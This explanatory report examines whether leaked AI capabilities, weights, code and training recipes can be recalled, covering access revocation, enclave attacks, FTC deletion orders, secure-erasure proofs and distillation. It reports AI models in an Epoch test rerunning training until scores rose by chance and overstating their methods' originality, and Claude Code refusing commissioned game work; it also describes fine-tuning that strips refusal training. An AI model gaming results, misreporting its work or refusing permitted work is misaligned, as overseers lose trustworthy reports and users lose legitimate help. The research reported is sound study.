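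### Is the delay worth the cost?

Restrictions on people mostly just delay the use of what they know, and the delay is longer if the restrictions start sooner. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix engineer from working for the American memory maker Micron. He had left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year non-compete, and less than five months of it remained when the court ruled. A year of garden leave starting on his last day of work would have delayed him longer, without a lawsuit. That may be all the protection an employer needs for a technique that competitors are likely to discover within a year anyway.

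Keeping a team from re-forming may be more useful than delaying any one member. The HieFo engineers who restarted the idle factory had worked together before. One of them alone at a foreign company would have had to train new colleagues first. A ban on recruiting former colleagues directly targets the re-forming of teams, and it restricts engineers much less than a non-compete because each remains free to change jobs. But a group can still leave on its own initiative, a possibility xAI found hard to rule out, and some California courts have refused to enforce these bans too.

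The broader rules harm many people who have done nothing wrong. Employers who worry about deemed exports may avoid hiring foreigners, or ask them for papers they don't need to show. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government claim that it had asked for such papers. Research suffers as well. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, under which it prosecuted academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success according to The Wire China. *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in 2023, surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese origin in the United States and found that 61 per cent had felt pressure to leave the country.

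In 1950 the United States government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. He had applied for American citizenship the year before. When he tried to leave, the government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

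## Can copied model weights be deleted, disabled or recalled?

Model weights are files, so they can be deleted in a way that an engineer's knowledge cannot, but deleting one copy leaves the others intact. A developer's remaining options depend mainly on who holds the weights and whether the holder has them in plain form, meaning unencrypted and readable by any program.

### When the developer keeps them

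Most customers of the leading AI companies use a model on the developer's servers and never receive its weights. Each request carries a secret key that identifies the account. To cut a customer off, the developer cancels the key, and the servers reject the next request.

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off access in seconds, without the customer's cooperation. Wired reported that Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. That month OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. OpenAI could do both because the weights had stayed on its own servers.

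Ending a customer's access is about as complete a reversal as is possible for the use of one particular model. But the customer keeps whatever it saved, including answers, code and any model it distilled from them. It may also come back under another name or through a reseller, so the developer has to know who its customers are.

### When a customer runs an encrypted copy

Some customers, such as banks and ministries, don't want to send their data to anyone else's servers. A developer can give them a copy that runs on their own machines but that they can't read. It works roughly like this:

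1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the scrambled file, but keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine starts in a protected mode that closes off part of the processor and its memory, even to the machine's owner. Engineers call the closed part a trusted execution environment.
3. The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it is about to run. It signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
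4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with the version it has approved. If both are right, it sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model, and the customer sees only the answers.

The developer can therefore check the machine remotely before sending it anything, as elsiejang1 explains in the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. To revoke the copy later, the developer stops sending the key, so the machine can't open the file the next time it starts.

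A machine that is already running keeps working because the key is in its memory. Expiring licences are meant to stop such machines. The licence is a signed message that names the chip and an end date, and the chip stops working on that date unless a new licence arrives. The chip needs a clock or counter that the owner can't turn back. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that would need a current licence for computations in a certain size range and would let weights leave only in encrypted form. It also says engineers would first have to solve several technical problems.

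All of this assumes that the lock holds against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With such access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted signing keys from servers with current Intel and AMD protection. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation, and the developer's server would then send the decryption key to an unlocked machine. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these features to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable when the servers are in a cloud company's guarded building, but less so when they are held by a customer whom the developer may later want to cut off.

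The memory of the AI chips themselves is also a weak point. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that common software stores the weights there in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so anyone who can read the memory can reassemble the model. It proposes scattering and shuffling the blocks, which should make this harder. An attacker only has to succeed once, because a customer with an unencrypted copy no longer needs a key.

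People who work on verification between rival states therefore tend to add guards and cameras. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that someone will have to physically watch the hardware for the foreseeable future. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* suggests combining attestation across a whole data centre with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers a more drastic design, a chip with one model's weights fused into the metal. It finds this possible in theory but very restrictive, since each model would need its own manufacturing process and leading designs keep changing.

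### When one known party has a plain copy

A developer that has to hand over plain weights can at least mark them. It can change some of the numbers very slightly, in a different way for each recipient, so that the developer can trace a leaked copy to the recipient it came from. Or it can train the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question, so that the developer can recognise the model even when it can only send it questions.

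In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. He responded mostly with good humour, and Mistral didn't get the model back.

A mark can only help to identify a copy. To do that, it has to survive compression and further training, and the developer has to find the copy or a service that runs it. The developer may never find stolen weights that someone uses quietly on a private machine.

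None of these protections can be added to a plain copy that has already left the developer's control. The developer can't change a file on someone else's disk, and a holder who agreed to encrypt it could keep the old version. The developer can still compare a suspect copy with its own original, but if every recipient got identical weights, the comparison won't show who leaked them. Expiring licences for chips are a partial exception, because they could stop a plain copy from running on chips that had the feature from the start, but they wouldn't delete or change the copy, or stop it from running on other chips.

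That leaves asking the holder to delete the copy, or getting a court or an agency to order it.

### The orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models because the companies had used the models unfairly or built them with data they shouldn't have had. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

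The best-documented case concerns Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, required the company to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly from users' biometric information within 90 days of the final order. The company had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Officials could demand records, interview staff who agreed to talk, and pose as customers.

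Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in 2022 that it had submitted the sworn statements on time. The public can read this report only because World Privacy Forum pressed for its release in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* and in earlier comments. The report proves only that the company swore it had destroyed the algorithms, although Mintz takes it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The company may well have destroyed them, since lying would have been a serious crime and it had little reason to keep the old models.

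Paravision had little reason to keep the old models because it had already replaced them. A company statement in the AI Incident Database says that it released a new face recognition model, trained without any Ever users' data, in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the settlement. The company was still selling face recognition when it wrote its compliance report, which described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. So it probably did destroy the copies as ordered, but it kept the ability to build and sell face recognition, along with whatever its engineers had learned from building the first version.

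In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The terms were much the same. The companies had 90 days to destroy the models and had to provide a sworn statement, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). No compliance report from WW seems to be public.

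The December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was wider. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The FTC required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and required Rite Aid's chief executive to certify compliance every year. Because copies spread, Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete theirs, but it could only pass the instruction on, and it isn't public whether they all complied.

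In a more recent case, deletion came twelve years after the data was shared. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reported that the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its owner on 30 March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of anything, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It said that it had never shared the data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether the models still exist elsewhere, for example in other models derived from them.

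The public knows about compliance in these cases only from the companies themselves, as it would under the certification clause in the HieFo order. An honest company may be mistaken, because engineers make backups and leave copies on machines they no longer use. And Linwei Ding signed an affidavit about deleted files while more than 14,000 pages were still in his account.

### Can anyone prove that a copy is gone?

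An inspector who watches a file being wiped can be confident that it is gone, but to know that no other copy exists, she would have to search everywhere one could be stored. All the weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fit on one portable drive. The holder can also encrypt a copy and give it an ordinary filename, so that even a search of the right disk finds nothing.

For a single machine, researchers have a much stronger method than watching. It's called proof of secure erasure, and the idea is to make the machine fill its whole memory with something else:

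1. The inspector sends a short random number, the seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate a very long series of values, each dependent on earlier ones, and writes them until no room is left.
3. The inspector asks for the values at places she picks at random, and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer.
4. If the machine has secretly kept other data in one of those places, the right value isn't there, and it has no time to calculate it again.

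The test depends on its deadline. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey measured a processor that could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in a thousandth of a second, and so arranged the values to need at least 65,536 steps each to recover, more than the processor could do in that time. The test also catches large files easily. Suppose a machine with 15 terabytes of disk keeps a hidden 1.6-terabyte model, about a tenth of the space. Each random question then has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the chance that 100 questions all miss it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

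samdorey's team has run the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. From speeds measured on data-centre hardware, the team estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. With the tray's disks it would take about 24 hours, because disks write slowly. Every connected machine has to go through this at the same time, since otherwise the holder could move the model from one to the next. A little memory (under one gigabyte, they expect) has to stay unwiped so that the machine can run at all.

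This would work for the machines in the room, but not for copies on a portable drive in a drawer or on a server the inspector doesn't know about.

### Watching for use instead

Nobody can search every place where a copy of the weights might be stored, so some researchers would rather check what data centres are doing. A stored copy does no harm until someone runs it, and running it for many users takes a lot of chips.

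Cankaya's design puts simple devices called network taps on the cables of a data centre. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic and give only these to the inspector, so she learns no secrets. The data centre keeps the full records, but the operator can't change them undetected because they would no longer match the hashes. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the data centre has to put the matching records into a sealed facility. Computers there repeat the work and report whether it was what the operator had declared. Cankaya argues that random checks are enough against a government that wants to cheat without being caught, because one discovery exposes it.

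*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies similar taps to every wire between a data centre and the outside world, to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. This could help before the weights leak, while the only copy is still inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that an inspector must know about every running copy of a model to monitor how people use it, so they suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre.

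These systems are mostly still proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check on data centres. Three are technical, using features of the chips, network taps, or sensors for things like power consumption. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas a whistleblower programme could start with little preparation. Whistleblowers may also be the best hope of finding a copy of the weights hidden on a drive, since someone must have hidden it.

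Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for months, which is what it takes to train a leading model or offer it to the public. But a copy of V4-Pro runs on a single machine with four chips, which an audit designed for thousands of chips would miss. One machine can't compete with a commercial service, but depending on the model, it might be enough for a small group that wants help with an attack.

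### When the public has them

The standard example of a leak is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the full set, more than 200 gigabytes. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files on to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

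Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or helped people to download them. Some sites complied, but by 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Copies were still easy to find years later. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. The requests may have made the first models slightly harder to find for a while, but did not recall them.

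LLaMA leaked from a group of approved users, and miqu from a customer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have been made public since.

A developer that publishes weights also gives up control over who uses them. After an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with commercial models hosted by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it "on our own infrastructure", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Z.ai's lack of control helped the defenders in this case, but Z.ai would have had no more control if the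 intruder had downloaded the same model.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which deals with personal data in trained models, treats sharing weights as irreversible, whether the developer publishes them or gives them to one known partner. If someone later asks the developer to erase their data, changing the developer's own copy doesn't change the copies others hold, so any protection has to be built into the weights before the developer shares them.

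### Can developers make the weights safe before release?

Developers usually protect a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, and they would like this training to survive when someone who has the weights alters them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with published weights against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means the model complied in a specific and convincing way. It counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

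All 21 models failed. Each model's worst score after tampering was above 0.74, and ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Five models had extra defences that other researchers had designed to prevent this. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the undefended one. Most of the models were small, but the two larger ones that Hossain and colleagues tried separately, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did no better.

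Some defences did help against a weaker attack, and the best result cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That might stop a careless user, but someone who has the weights can keep trying for as long as they like.

These scores measure whether a model will answer, and a small model may not know much that is dangerous. Another approach is to remove the knowledge itself. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular data. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model without that data, which is very expensive for a large model, so researchers look for shortcuts that edit the existing weights.

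The shortcuts have a poor record. Che, Casper and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods, which had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Developers' tests can miss this. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that for models trained in the usual way, outputs can't prove that data are gone, because an edited model can pass every test of its answers while the information remains in its earlier layers. It offers a method that provably deletes data, but only for models computed by exact formulas from features fixed in advance. Those models classified fewer than half the images correctly on a standard ten-category test, and the method hasn't been tried on language models.

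A developer could instead try to prove that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly. Cryptographic proofs can show this without revealing the data. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) reports that for big models these proofs become so large and slow that engineers often use them only for small fragments. In any case, such a proof would cover only the copy the developer edited.

The most promising results come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering had little effect on their performance in unrelated subjects. Filtering worked far better than the editing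 methods, but the developer has to decide what to leave out before training the model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

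## Can leaked code and training recipes be taken back?

Someone who copies model weights has to keep using those numbers, or others derived from them, so the developer has some chance of recognising the copy. Code is easier to disguise, because a programmer or an AI tool can rewrite a program in another language to do the same job without sharing a line with the original. Anthropic faced this problem on 31 March 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers.

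### How the code got out

Claude Code is a harness, the same kind of software that Manus had built around other companies' models. It runs on the customer's computer, and Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of software for programmers. Customers normally get a compressed version that is hard to read. Developers trace errors in that version with a source map, a file that links each piece of it to the original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 was released with its source map included. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

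The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X, where millions saw the post. Within hours, copies had spread across GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic attributed the leak to "human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data had got out. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the same thing had happened in February 2025.

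The leak didn't include the weights of any Claude model. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that it showed how the tool decides what information to give the model and how it turns a request into a series of actions. Outsiders had already worked out some of this by taking the published version apart, but they knew less about Anthropic's plans. The code had switches for dozens of apparently finished features that Anthropic hadn't released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Competitors who read that list would still know what Anthropic was building even if every copy of the code disappeared.

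### The takedown notice

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a website that hosts a copy, without a judge reviewing the claim first. If the site doesn't remove the copy quickly, it may be liable itself.

Anthropic's takedown notice led GitHub to disable far more than the leaked code. On GitHub, a copy of a project, called a fork, stays linked to the original. Under GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, an owner normally has to name each fork it objects to. But this network had more than 100 projects, and Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent did, so GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). GitHub did this in response to a single notice, although Jenkins writes of 8,100 notices.

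Many of those projects were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had made public. A spokesperson said, in a statement quoted by Analytics Insight, that the project named in the notice belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public project. Within hours Anthropic had narrowed the notice to one project and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. GitHub had briefly taken down about 80 other projects for each one Anthropic meant to remove. The notice did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

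### What the law can reach after a rewrite

Overnight, Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of the program from TypeScript into Python. Jin published the result as "claw-code", and 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it in a day, which O'Reilly calls the fastest rise in the site's history. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to Wall Street Journal passages reproduced on the discussion site Slashdot (2026). This worked for at least a month, since claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April.

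Copyright protects how a program is written but not the methods it uses. In the 1980s a programmer at Altai, an American software company, built one of its products partly from code belonging to his former employer, Computer Associates. After Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight other programmers rewrite the product without his help, which took about six months. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the new version didn't infringe, though Altai still had to pay damages for the old one.

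Jin's rewrite took one night, but it might not pass the same test. Altai kept its rewriters apart from the programmer who knew the copied code, whereas an AI tool that translates leaked code has read all of it. Jenkins suspects that claw-code is a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission. According to the project, independent audits found no Anthropic code in it, but no court has compared the two programs.

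Anthropic might also have trouble proving that it owns the copyright. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, and American courts have held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Courts have not yet settled whether an engineer who directs an AI tool is the author of what it writes, and the answer may differ from file to file.

Trade-secret law covers methods as well as wording. It can apply to someone who learns a secret through another person's mistake, if they had reason to know it was a secret. But the information must still be secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against republishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had spread so widely online that the method was probably no longer secret. The same objection would apply to code that thousands of people copied within hours. A patent would cover a method in any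 programming language, but only if the company had applied for one, which means publishing the method.

A developer can also try to restrict the tools used to rewrite leaked code. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that programmers complained in November 2026 that Claude Code had started refusing to recreate existing games, even when a client had commissioned the work. A similar rule against rewriting leaked code would slow some people down. But Jin used a competitor's tool, with free credits from xAI that Jin said "greatly helped". Anyone can also download a capable coding model and run it without such rules.

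Government orders to delete code are also weaker when AI tools can easily rewrite it. Chinese officials reportedly gave Meta several weeks to remove Manus's technology from its systems. A company given such an order could have an AI tool rewrite whatever it wanted to keep, delete the originals and truthfully report that the files were gone. Nothing public suggests that Meta did this.

### What a recipe contains and what it is worth

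A training recipe can be even smaller than code. It usually covers:

- the data mixture, meaning how much of the text comes from web pages, computer code, mathematics and so on, and which pages to throw out
- the architecture, or how the network's layers are built and connected
- the optimiser settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights and how many examples go into a step
- the order of the stages, for example whether the best data comes early or late
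- the reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is fixed

An engineer can remember the main points of the first four, but the environments are software, and a large developer may have thousands of them. Investigators can search for those files, and a former employee would need a long time to rebuild them from memory.

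Economists of AI usually express the value of a better recipe as the computing power it saves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A year's lead in recipes then works out as follows:

- 12 months ÷ 8 months = 1.5 halvings
- 2^1.5 = about 2.8

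A company with a year-old recipe would need about $280 million of computing to match what a company with the current recipe gets for $100 million. The range for that figure is $180 million to $530 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the computing needed for the same result was by then falling about fourfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 to one change, the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They also found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, so a small group with a stolen recipe may gain much less from it than a large laboratory would. Google researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of the more recent progress comes from techniques those companies have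 kept secret.

Even one published technique is hard to value. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, an optimiser that appeared in 2024, gave the same results as the usual method with about half the computing. But when Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025) tuned the usual method more carefully, the speed-up from optimisers of this type was only 1.4 times for small models and 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters. Someone who steals a recipe likewise can't tell which parts matter without paying for trial runs.

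### Would rivals find a secret recipe anyway?

A government has little reason to try to recover a technique that competitors would soon discover themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the recipe secret and showed users only summaries of the reasoning. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its training method.

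The secret may have been unusually hard to keep, because OpenAI's announcement had revealed that the general approach worked. A company can hardly sell a product without giving away that much. The independence of DeepSeek's work is also disputed. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, though it said the web pages used for its underlying model could have included some AI-written text.

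*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a more controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group, which used AI systems in place of rival engineers. Epoch AI wanted to find out whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the model had never seen.

The human technique came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning for coding trains the model only on whether a whole attempt succeeded. The new method, SDPO, also uses the error message. The model is given its attempt again along with the error message, which improves its predictions of what each next word should have been. It is then trained to make those predictions without the message.

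Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from older techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5 reached 2 per cent according to the full report by Owen (2026), while the summary says only that its technique failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and described their methods as more original than they were.

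Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of recalling it. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text.

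The first result suggests that a secret technique can stay secret for a while, even from capable systems that know the surrounding field and are trying to beat the same baseline. A test by the AI company Prime Intellect supports this, since its models were also cut off from the internet and none produced a fundamentally new method. But this is only modest evidence about rival companies. Epoch tested a single technique, and a laboratory with 50,000 chips uses 3,000 chip-hours in less than four minutes. Rival laboratories also have experienced researchers, who share ideas at conferences and change jobs. Owen and Bye add that the models are improving exceptionally fast, so the same test may produce a different result in a year.

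The second result is worse news for anyone who wants to take an idea back. The SDPO paper came out in January, and by the autumn at least two commercial models had learned the method. Withdrawing the paper now wouldn't remove the method from those models or from the memory of anyone who had read it. But the models still couldn't reproduce the original result, and a human team might also need practice. The tacit knowledge remains hard to acquire, and a government trying to contain a published technique could now protect little else.

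### Distillation leaves nothing to return

Distillation lets a company gain some of a rival's ability without seeing the rival's code or training recipe. The company can train its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's work and use those grades for reinforcement learning.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" (Financial Times, quoted in PC Gamer). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations, and Google described attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

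The US government took up the accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. On 8 September, the NSA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that named the same three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. The advisory lists which American models each company went after and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

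The Chinese embassy in Washington had called the April accusation "pure slander". Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself, describing it as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters reported in November. It is indeed a legitimate and widely used method, as Paganini (2026) acknowledges in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. DeepSeek uses it on its own models, and so do American companies. The American complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, which restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

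People disagree more about how much of China's progress distillation explains. CyberScoop quotes the three agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling it only "part of the reason" for the rapid progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

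The agencies' claim looks too strong, at least for DeepSeek. If each of the company's 150,000 exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, they would total 750 million tokens, about one for every 44,000 in V4-Pro's training data. This comparison understates their value, because developers use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model a great deal. Anthropic could also count only the traffic it detected. But a model's answers don't show how its layers are connected or how its owner trained it cheaply, and DeepSeek has published its own solutions to both problems. Distillation may well have mattered more for MiniMax, which had almost ninety times as many exchanges.

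A government trying to reverse a distillation campaign would have trouble saying what the recipient should give back. The original company still has its weights, code and recipe, and the recipient has text it requested and a model it trained itself. A court could in principle order the recipient to delete both, as the FTC did with models built on improperly obtained data. But the six companies are in China, beyond the practical reach of American courts, and all of them have published the weights of some of their models. If those models contain abilities learned from Claude or ChatGPT, people around the world already have copies.

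American companies can close accounts and get better at spotting the next campaign. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that abilities built through such campaigns may not hold up as detection improves. If he's right, the recipients will fall behind when they can no longer query the newest models, but they'll keep what they have already learned.

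## Has technical know-how ever been lost or given up?

Technical skill lasts only while people practise and teach it, whereas files last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Engineers have forgotten how to make some things, and one country has dismantled its own nuclear weapons. These cases are the best evidence that a capability can be undone, but nearly all of them come from physics and weapons, so how far they apply to AI depends on how similar it is to those fields.

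### The lasers that would not work

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Collins traced twelve main transfers of information, and in four of them a person had moved for a long period.

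Secrecy explains some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But even the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and its lead to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

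Know-how also includes knowing what doesn't matter. Researchers at one laboratory found the electrodes for their laser impossible to make because they thought the machining had to be very precise. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

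Russian scientists measured how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy, and Western laboratories didn't manage to repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

The barrier around the TEA laser was much less durable. Two Canadian firms were soon making it for sale, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

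### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

The Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that building a bomb takes practical skill as well as physics, contrary to the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the physics is in every library. In their view, if nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for about two generations, that skill would die with the people who had it. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to work out much of the method again, even with the old drawings.

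Their first piece of evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States designed its bombs, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The theory had been mostly in place at the start, but the engineering needed many more people.

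Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, couldn't replace judgement learned from experienced colleagues and from tests. A newspaper article by the pair, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most. Such judgement can weaken quite quickly. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some staff recalled that their colleagues began to trust the calculations too much. A test after the pause showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

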